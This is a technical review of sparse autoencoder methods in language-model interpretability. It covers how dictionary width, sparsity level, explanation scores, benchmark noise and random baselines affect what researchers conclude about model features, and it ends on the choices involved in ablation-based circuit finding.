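A narrower SAE has less absorption but more hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when two features are correlated and the SAE has room for only one, it mixes part of the second into the latent for the first.

The reconstruction error causes this. Suppose, as in one of their toy models, that feature 1 is active alone 30 per cent of the time, both features are active 10 per cent of the time, and the SAE has a single latent. The features are perpendicular and have length 1.

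- If the latent points exactly along feature 1, it reconstructs that feature perfectly but misses feature 2 entirely. The average squared error is 0.1 × 1 = 0.100.
- If it tilts to (0.96, 0.28), its error is 0.078 when feature 1 is active alone and 0.462 when both are active. The average is 0.3 × 0.078 + 0.1 × 0.462 = 0.070.

Training therefore favors the impure latent. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help here, because feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, so the impure latent fires no more often than a pure one would. With these features, adding a second latent would replace the hedging with absorption. An ordinary SAE can thus misrepresent a pair of features at either width when one implies the other.

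To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, then continued training one copy with 64 added latents and another without them. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones represent, their decoder directions should shift along the new latents' directions. The researchers subtracted the shift expected along random directions and averaged the rest over the old latents. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, there was far more hedging at widths of 4,096 and below than at larger widths, but some remained even at 65,536.

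Part of this drop may come from the experiment's design. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half but a dictionary of 65,536 by only 0.1 per cent, so a typical old latent in the large dictionary is less likely to be related to any of the new ones. A case study gives more direct evidence of the mechanism. The researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent came to represent style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to style sheets.

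A researcher who had only the smaller SAE could easily assume that the "rel" latent represents only "rel". Steering with it would also push the model slightly towards style sheets, and the researcher might conclude that the model itself associates "rel" with style sheets.

### Comparing a small dictionary with a large one

The larger of two dictionaries could contain only finer versions of the smaller one's latents, or it could represent things that the smaller one misses. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to distinguish these two cases. They used eight SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two SAEs from Gemma Scope.

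1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller one.
2. Call the latent *novel* if this value is below a threshold, 0.7 for GPT-2, and a *reconstruction latent* otherwise.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE. The reconstruction should improve if they carry missing information.
4. Swap groups of reconstruction latents for their counterparts in the smaller SAE. Simply adding them would represent the same information twice.

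Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 (43 per cent) were novel compared with the SAE that had 768. Adding them to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10 per cent. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Researchers looking for a "make sure" feature in the model would therefore find one with the larger SAE but not with the smaller one.

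Some latents would have no match even if the width stayed the same, because training starts from random values. Leask and colleagues found that 94 per cent of latents had a match above 0.7 in another SAE of the same size, so retraining alone would make only about 6 per cent count as "novel". The choice of threshold is a bigger concern, because the share of novel latents rises with it. They chose 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope after exploring how adding latents affected the error.

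To test whether the latents of a large SAE are basic units, they also trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had a dictionary of 2,304 directions and used about four of them to rebuild each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts such as science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about the size of the meta-SAE.

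A single latent in a large dictionary can therefore look like a combination of several in a small one. The parts are not necessarily more fundamental, though. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, and it was trained to find shared, sparse parts. The capital E may also result from absorption, which adds a general direction such as "starts with E" to a specific latent. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete set of basic features.

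### How much downstream results change

The effect of width can be very small when a study combines many latents or averages over many tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on SAE latents from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a text is spam. For each task, they took the latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They varied the number of latents and tried every available SAE at that layer, up to a width of about a million. Averaged over tasks, narrower SAEs did slightly better, but performance barely changed with width, and L0 mattered more.

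Width may still matter for individual tasks, despite this average. When Leask and colleagues used a single latent to classify texts in eight datasets, accuracy varied irregularly with width, and the pattern differed between datasets. Splitting should produce this irregularity, since a width that isolates one concept may divide another among several latents. A probe that can use 128 latents can combine the latents that represent a divided concept.

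In studies from 2026, the effect of dictionary width likewise ranges from almost none to large. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares how strongly changes in script, wording, language and meaning affect the active latents in Gemma 3 27B. The results were nearly identical with SAEs of 16,000 and 262,000 latents. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports what share of the latents disrupted by fine-tuning are "collateral" rather than specific to the new task. For a model trained to call software tools, the share at layer 22 fell from 42.5 per cent at a width of 16,000 to 26.0 per cent at 65,000 and 12.0 per cent at 262,000. The trend was less stable at layer 7.

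Collateral changes appear at every width, so the claim that they exist doesn't depend on which width is chosen. But a reader who saw only the first figure would think that nearly half of the disrupted latents were unrelated to the task, while the last figure suggests about one in eight. These percentages also have different denominators, because each width has its own set of latents.

Counts of latents have the same problem. *ELROND* (2026) trained SAEs of six widths on 50,000 gradients from an image generator, all for the concept "monster". The number of latents used at least once grew about sixfold, from 1,497 in the smallest SAE (2,048 latents) to 9,228 in the largest (65,536 latents). The paper concludes that extra capacity mostly goes unused and adopts the smallest width. But many unused latents are unsurprising in the largest SAE, because it has more latents than there were training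 examples.

The suitable width can also vary with depth. *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (2026) applied one selection rule at five layers of a speech model. It chose a dictionary 12 times as wide at layer 26 as at layer 3, although no width at layer 3 cleanly met the rule.

### The width that comes with the download

Researchers usually download an SAE rather than train one at every width they might want, so the publisher partly determines the width. Lieberum and colleagues offer two widths at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For the 9B model, the widths available at every layer are 16,000 and 131,000, and only layer 20 has all seven widths. The 27B model has a single width, at three layers. A study that relies on these SAEs can therefore use a width of 65,000 at every layer of the 2B model but not of the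 9B model.

Some comparisons are impossible because no SAE of the required width has been released. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) compares a new SAE design with 32,000 latents to released SAEs of the same width. Gemma Scope has no SAE of that width at layer 20, so only one other SAE could serve as a baseline at that layer.

Demonstrations and sample code also steer users towards particular widths. The Gemma Scope demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, uses a 16,000-latent SAE from Lieberum and colleagues. Google's model card for *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a set of SAEs for one of the Gemma 3 models, generally recommends widths of 64,000 or 256,000, but its sample code loads an SAE with a width of 16,000. A researcher who copies the code therefore uses a width outside the card's recommendation without having made a choice they would think to report.

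The 2026 studies of fine-tuning and of labels both used Gemma Scope 2, but the first based its main results on a width of 262,000 latents and the second on 16,000. Both papers compare widths, so readers can judge the difference. If a paper names only the suite, readers can't tell which width it used.

Comparing released SAEs does not perfectly isolate the effect of width either, because the amount of training data and the L0 can also differ. For Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum and colleagues trained the 16,000-latent SAEs on 4 billion tokens, the 65,000-latent ones on 8 billion and the million-latent ones on 16 billion. The same L0 is also a smaller share of a larger dictionary. An L0 of 80 is 0.49 per cent of a 16,384-latent dictionary but 0.03 per cent of one with 262,144. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) usefully lists the width, L0 and percentage of latents active at once for every dictionary behind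 its validation results.

### Nested dictionaries

One response is to train several widths at once. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces a dictionary made of nested parts, like Russian dolls. The first 128 latents might have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss is the sum over all these levels:

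Σₘ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ),

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and Sₘ is their sparsity penalty.

This penalizes absorption. If the latent for "starts with S" is in an inner level and the latent for "short" is only in an outer one, switching off the first latent on the word "short" worsens the inner reconstruction, and the second latent cannot correct it. General latents therefore tend to keep firing where they should, while later latents add detail.

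But the inner levels are narrow SAEs, so they suffer from hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues propose weighting the levels to balance the two errors. In a toy model with one parent feature and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks. Higher weights did better on a test of removing spurious concepts, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain why. They also show that a single set of weights cannot always cancel both errors for every feature.

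Artificial data allow a stricter test because the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best but reconstructed the activations poorly, so a researcher who chose an SAE by reconstruction error would have rejected them.

Researchers who use nested dictionaries must still choose the total width and the inner sizes. According to its release notes, *a bunch of matryoshka saes* uses narrower inner levels than the original work, to make very frequent features easier to study, and its settings were "not aggressively optimized". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states that nesting does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

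### Width as a level of detail

Leask and colleagues suggest trying several widths to see which suits the task, rather than searching for one correct width. Someone who wants to remove all base64 text from a dataset needs one broad latent, while someone studying how a model distinguishes digits from letters in base64 needs the more specific latents it splits into. On this view, the narrow and wide SAEs in the giving example describe the same activations at different levels of detail.

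That works well when the task supplies its own measure of success, such as accuracy on new texts. The researcher must then choose the width on separate data, or the selection will bias the score upward. It works less well for finding out what the model represents, because no score shows which level of detail matches the model's own computation. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no way to find the right width for a given task. Some differences between widths are also errors rather than differences in detail, as when a latent misses "short".

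### Consistent features

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should first make sure that independent training runs find the same features. They propose to match the latents of two dictionaries one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and report the average:

MCC = (1/n) max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|,

where aᵢ and bⱼ are matched decoder directions and n is the size of the smaller dictionary. A value of 1 means that the two dictionaries contain the same directions. For TopK SAEs of equal width trained on language-model activations, they reached about 0.80, which they take as evidence that high consistency is achievable. They also cite earlier work in which as few as 30 per cent of features overlapped between runs of standard SAEs.

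Such a check would make comparisons between widths easier to interpret. The finding that 43 per cent of latents were novel in GPT-2 is informative because SAEs of the same size matched so well. If only 30 per cent of latents had reappeared after retraining, random starting values alone could have produced the 43 per cent figure.

However, dictionaries that are consistent at one width may not agree with those of another width. Song and colleagues define their main measure for dictionaries of equal size. The general formula accepts unequal sizes, but comparing 16,384 latents with 65,536 would leave three quarters of the larger dictionary unmatched, including most of its new latents. Latents with similar directions can also behave differently. Noël found that closely matched latents often activate most strongly on different tokens.

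Independently trained SAEs can also share the same error. Absorption lowers the training loss, so two well-trained SAEs may both learn a "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on "short". Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs trained on synthetic data recovered the true features almost perfectly, with an MCC of 0.97. But those SAEs had as many latents as there were true features, and as many active latents as there were active features, and neither number is known for a language model. The synthetic features were also active independently of one another.

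## Choosing the sparsity level and the scores that justify it

Nobody knows how many features are active at a typical token in a language model, so a researcher has to choose an L0 and usually justifies the choice with a score.

### How researchers set L0

Some SAE designs fix L0 directly. A TopK SAE with k = 50 has 50 active latents at every token. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch, so one token may have 30 active latents and another 70, and the average per token may not be a whole number.

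In a JumpReLU SAE, a latent is active only when its input exceeds a threshold that training adjusts separately for each latent. The researcher sets the weight λ of the sparsity penalty, trains the SAE and measures the resulting L0. Getting an L0 near 50 may take several training runs with different values of λ.

Researchers have mostly treated the choice of sparsity level as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, with no right answer. Papers that introduce a new SAE design usually plot error against L0 and prefer the design with the lowest curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, object that these plots imply any sufficiently low L0 is as good as another. They argue that there is a correct L0, below which nearly every latent mixes several features.

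### Five features and slightly too few latents

Their evidence starts with artificial activations with known features. The smallest example has five features, which are perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each is active 40 per cent of the time, so on average 5 × 0.4 = 2 are active at once. They call this average the true L0. Feature 0 tends to be active together with each of features 1 to 4, and there are no other correlations.

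A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, and it moved away from that solution. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive amount of feature 0, but none of one another's features. When they reversed the correlations, so that feature 0 tended to be absent when the others were present, the same latents gained a negative amount of it. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

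This SAE started at the correct solution and training moved it away, so the training loss must favour the mixture. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Features A and B each have strength 1 and are active half the time, and the L0 is too low for the SAE to use its latent for A. The SAE can still add a constant amount of A to every reconstruction through the decoder's bias, and add more whenever latent B fires.

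| Relation of A to B | A active when B is | A active when B is not | Best constant amount of A | Best amount of A in latent B | Error for A, pure latent B | Error for A, mixed latent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tend to occur together | 70% | 30% | 0.3 | +0.4 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tend to exclude each other | 30% | 70% | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

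With a pure latent for B, the SAE's best estimate of A is always 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. With a mixed latent, the estimate can be 0.7 when B's state makes A likely and 0.3 when it makes A unlikely, which lowers the error to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In general, the error falls from v to v(1 − ρ²), where v is the variance of A and ρ is its correlation with B. The mixture improves the reconstruction without reducing sparsity because it uses no extra latents.

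An SAE with an L0 of 1.8 leaves out a feature only on some inputs, so it has a weaker incentive of the same kind. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error. The effect resembles the hedging that occurs when a dictionary is too narrow, except that here the SAE has a latent for every feature but cannot use enough of them at once.

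### A wrong dictionary that reconstructs better

A larger example has 50 features in 100 dimensions with random correlations. The probability that a feature is active falls evenly from 0.345 for the most frequent to 0.05 for the rarest, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned the correct features. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, some latents also mixed features, but many were still correct.

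The researchers then built an SAE directly from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 samples was 4.88, while the SAE they had trained at the same L0, with its impure latents, had an error of 2.73. Anyone who compared the two on a sparsity–reconstruction plot would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

The stated probabilities account for the figure of 4.88. They add up to 9.9 active features per input on average, so a pure dictionary that can use only 5 has to leave out about 4.9, and each omission adds an error of 1 if the features have strength 1. These figures also put the true L0 nearer 10 than 11, which makes no difference to a comparison at 5. The trained SAE had a small advantage because it could learn a bias, while the researchers set the true dictionary's bias to zero. If the features have strength 1, a fitted bias would remove well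 under a quarter of the true dictionary's error, so most of the gap must come from the mixing.

How L0 changes during training also affects what an SAE learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs that both spent the last 5,000 of 30,000 steps at an L0 of 11. The one that started at 20 and was gradually lowered to 11 learned the correct features, while the one that started at 2 and rose to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end. Two SAEs with the same published L0 can therefore differ because of their training schedules, which few users would think to check.

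### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

In a language model, a researcher cannot compare latents with the true features, but can compare them with one another. Suppose that two latents should point along perpendicular features B and C and that each has taken on 0.4 of feature A. Their directions are then (0.4, 1, 0) and (0.4, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.14 instead of 0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average this overlap over all pairs of latents:

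c_dec = 2 / (h(h − 1)) · Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|, summed over all pairs i < j,

where h is the width and dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. In the 50-feature example, c_dec was lowest at the stated true L0. It requires no labelled data, but the researcher does have to train SAEs at many values of L0.

They did this with BatchTopK SAEs of 32,768 latents at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, c_dec rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes on the SAEs' latents also did best at an L0 near 200 when tested on the more than 100 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. Many SAEs that researchers download are much sparser. A quick search of Neuronpedia turned up many with an L0 below 100, even for large models.

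A poor choice of L0 moderately reduces a probe's performance. In another sweep at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which went up to an L0 of about 3,000, probes with 16 latents had F1 scores of roughly 0.78 to 0.84. Such a probe can undo some of the mixing by combining latents, but someone who interprets a single latent cannot. As with hedging, that person might think the model links two features that only the SAE has mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this mixing is also why steering with single latents often disappoints, because a mixed latent pushes the model towards combinations of features that never occur together in ordinary text.

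The figure of 200 is approximate. Llama's c_dec curve has a clear minimum, but Gemma's at layer 5 is almost flat over a wide range that includes its minimum. The value of 200 comes from the "elbow" just before the curve rises steeply, which matches the probing results but takes some judgement to locate. At layer 12, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

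A single L0 may also not suit every latent. Most latents' directions overlapped less with typical activations in a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750 than in one with an L0 of 200. Less overlap is a sign of purer latents, but some latents overlapped far more at 750. The researchers suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and still too low for others. This could explain why JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, do much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

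The argument assumes that concepts are directions and that an activation is the sum of the active ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite earlier work in which some concepts form circles rather than single directions, and a "true L0" is hard to define for those concepts. Their toy features are also perpendicular to each other, but 32,768 directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations cannot all be perpendicular.

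An SAE may need the correct L0 to find the true features, but crowding of that kind can stop it from finding them even when its width and L0 are both correct. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 random features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But the TopK design recovered only 43 per cent of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the frequent ones. When all features were equally frequent, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them and the BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200.

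### Scores for explanations

If reconstruction error cannot justify a dictionary, a researcher might check whether its latents make sense to a reader. There can be tens of thousands of latents, so language models have to do most of the checking. One model is given texts on which a latent is active and writes a short description, such as "words for giving". Another model uses the description to predict where the latent will be active. More accurate predictions give the latent a higher score.

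Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested four versions of this score:

- Simulation: the model predicts how strongly the latent will fire, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- Detection: the model picks out the texts on which the latent fires, and the score is an AUROC.
- Fuzzing: the model judges whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that fit the description, and the score is again an AUROC.
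- Purity: the model rates how clearly each text fits the description, and the score is high if the texts with the strongest activations are the ones that fit.

They applied these scores to SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small research model, and the much larger Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 latents in each condition. They varied four things that a paper might not mention. They took texts from the Pile (a mixed collection on which both models' SAEs had been trained), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and computer code. For each latent, they drew five random sets of ten example texts from the 100 that activated it most. They used either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions, and they reworded each description three times.

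To measure stability they used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between latents:

ICC = v(between latents) / (v(between latents) + v(within latents)).

The ICC is 1 if each latent gets the same score every time, and about 0 if one score does not help predict the next. By their rule of thumb, values below 0.50 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

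| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

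Rewording a description hardly affects most scores, but drawing ten different example texts from the same collection makes a latent's score almost unpredictable. The choice of texts therefore affects which latents rank as "most interpretable". Two random selections of ten latents from 250 would share 0.4 latents on average. The ten latents with the highest simulation, detection or purity scores on one draw shared about that many, or fewer, with the top ten on another draw.

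Some latents respond only to code, so a latent's score may reasonably change between Wikipedia and computer code. Differences in the type of text cannot explain the instability between different draws from one collection, and probably don't explain the instability between the Pile and C4, which both consist of general text. Some of the noise may come from small tests. Detection, for instance, uses ten texts that activate the latent and ten that do not. Korznikov and colleagues used 100 texts per latent, which should make a single latent's score more stable.

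Van der Ben and colleagues also compared these sources of variance with differences between three SAE designs. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7 per cent. For purity, the draw accounted for 67 per cent on Pythia and 62 per cent on Apertus. SAE design accounted for at most 11 per cent, for detection on Apertus, where the text collection accounted for 50 per cent. They conclude that comparisons of explanation scores across papers may reflect the scoring procedure rather than the SAEs.

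The conclusion is more convincing for text collections than for random draws. Average scores barely changed in most conditions, so the draw's 59 per cent is probably mainly noise in the scores of individual latents. Latents in different SAEs do not correspond to each other, so the effect of SAE design can be seen only in the average, where this noise largely cancels. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 per latent, it has a standard deviation of only 0.2/√250 = 0.013 in the average of 250 latents. Changing the text collection, however, can shift the average. On Pythia, mean simulation scores ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across the four collections, and mean detection scores from 0.655 to 0.688.

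An average explanation score can therefore help compare SAEs with different L0s if the rest of the procedure stays the same. One latent's score from a single draw is weak evidence about that latent. The variance shares are approximate because the researchers did not try every combination of settings. They also used only one scoring model and one layer per model.

### How reliable benchmark scores are

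SAEBench, the most widely used suite of tests for SAEs, combines an explanation score with several others. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test five times with different random seeds on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. The SAE was the same every time, so any difference between runs is noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs with one run each must differ by about

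2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93s

before the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

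The last two tests rely on ablation. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a probe on data in which two properties always coincide, such as being a doctor and being male. They then ablate the latents most associated with the unwanted property and measure how much of the probe's bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they ablate the latents that matter most to a probe for one class, such as one profession, and check whether the probes for other classes stay accurate.

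Both tests have worse problems than noise. Chanin trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and found that both scores, measured with 500 latents ablated, fell during training. He also trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features. With ten latents ablated, SCR agreed fairly well with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones (a rank correlation of 0.65). With 500, the correlation was −0.64, so changing this benchmark setting made better SAEs tend to score lower. Even with ten, the standard setting, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using either test.

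Probing performed best, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for features within the SAE's capacity. However, a probe can set its own threshold for each latent, so probing does not penalise latents that fire too often. In the same artificial data, directions still matched well at high L0, but latents fired at the right times less accurately. The peak in probing scores near an L0 of 200 in language models is therefore better evidence that 50 is too low than that 200 is low enough.

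These tests don't help much with small decisions. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each, that differed only in the number of nested levels. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that stood out from training noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including probing on five datasets with one latent, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. Someone who had trained each variant once could easily have reported any of these variants as the best.

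The tests on language models do not show whether a reliable score measures the right thing. The comparisons during training all used Gemma 2 2B, so the tests could rank differently on other models.

### SAEs for networks that have learned nothing

A reliable score might still be high for uninteresting reasons. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. Some versions used the model's weights from before training, and others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. These networks had learned nothing from text, except that one version kept the trained embeddings.

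For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores of the random versions overlapped with those of the trained model. Detection scores were also similar, as were reconstruction measures in many settings. Fuzzing does detect a complete lack of structure, since scores fell nearly to chance when the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token. The random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

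The high scores make sense if one considers what a random network does with text. The word "gift" still enters as the same vector each time, and a latent can learn to fire on it. "The word gift" is then an accurate description and deserves a high score, even though the network has computed nothing of interest. To distinguish such latents from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

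H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is token i's share of the latent's total activation in its strongest examples. H is 0 for a latent that fires on one token only. In trained models it rose with depth, but in random ones it stayed low. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, because a latent that fires on many unrelated tokens also has a high value. Still, it separated the trained and random models where the explanation score could not.

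### Dictionaries that have learned very little

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions, so training could change the thresholds and the decoder but not the patterns each latent responds to. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, they let the decoder's directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

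The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Causal editing measures whether swapping latents can change one fact, such as the country in which the model places Paris, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
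|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder soft-frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing and 0.87 against 0.90 for explanation. But the baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline does well on all the measures, and with five latents, the fully trained SAE beats all three baselines by at least 0.05. In their significance tests across models, layers and designs, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It was also significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent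 and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The baselines are also only partly random. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, which is what probing and explanation scores measure. A soft-frozen direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 allows a lot of learning. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a perpendicular cosine of at most 0.31, probing with one latent fell to 0.637 and causal editing to 0.681. Those scores are still closer to the fully trained SAE's than one would expect if they depended on well-aligned directions.

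The frozen encoder is the stricter test because its latents respond to random patterns. It scores clearly worse than the fully trained SAE in every column, but about 30 per cent of its latents still have explanation scores above 0.7. With tens of thousands of latents, some will fit a concept by chance.

### How far a score can justify one width and L0

A score's margin over a random baseline is more informative than the score alone, provided that the test can measure that margin. An explanation score of 0.90 is less impressive for an SAE when a soft-frozen SAE reached 0.88. In probing with one latent, the fully trained SAE led the frozen decoder by 0.029. This is below 0.035, Chanin's estimate of the smallest reliable difference for the five-dataset version of the test, which Korznikov and colleagues used. One run of each SAE would therefore not reliably distinguish a learned dictionary from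 one with random directions. The version with 113 datasets could detect a gap of that size, so the problem may lie partly in the test rather than in the SAEs.

A score best justifies a setting when it measures performance on the researcher's intended task. Someone who needs a probe for the concept of giving can choose the SAE's width and L0, like the layer, by accuracy on validation sentences. For this purpose, the SAE's latents don't need to match the model's own features, and a setting that scored 0.002 lower would have worked just as well.

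The same accuracy is much weaker support for a claim about what the model represents. For such a claim, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results justify avoiding a very low L0 and suggest starting near 200 for SAEs like theirs. The results do not justify choosing 200 over 150 or 300. They also do not show which L0 suits a dictionary of 16,000 or a million latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested L0 at only one width. A researcher who finds a latent for giving at an L0 of 200 would have to look for it at several nearby L0 values and at other widths before attributing it to the model rather than the dictionary.

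## Ablation methods, metrics and thresholds for calling a component important

Finding a circuit takes several calculations, each with more than one defensible setting. Researchers usually build circuits from connections, or edges. A connection carries the output of one component to one later component, so cutting it stops only that later component from receiving the output. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model. Most of the circuits they list contain fewer than 40.

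### From scores to a circuit

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Score every connection on every input by ablating it.
2. Combine each connection's scores over all the inputs.
3. Keep the connections whose combined scores are high enough.
4. Test the faithfulness of the resulting circuit.

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Replacement activation | zero; the average over a set of texts; the activation from an altered prompt ("swapped-in"); the activation after adding noise to the input |
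| Measure of the effect | logit difference; probability of the right answer; KL divergence; accuracy |
| Combining inputs | mean; median |
| Selection | every connection above a fixed threshold; the k highest |

The simplest ablation replaces a component's value with zero, but according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Optimal ablation instead uses the constant that least harms the model's predictions.

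Exact scoring needs a separate run for every connection and every input. With 1,000 inputs, that is more than 32 million runs for GPT-2 small. Many researchers therefore estimate the scores with edge attribution patching (EAP):

score ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a,

where a is the normal activation, a′ its replacement and L the measure of the effect. The estimate is exact only if L changes in a straight line between a and a′. EAP-IG, the method that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced, averages the gradient over several points along the way.

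The second step, combining scores across inputs, can alone determine whether a connection is included in the circuit. A connection that scores 0.05 on nine inputs and 1.00 on a tenth has a mean of 0.145 and a median of 0.05. With a threshold of 0.10, it is included only if the researcher uses the mean.

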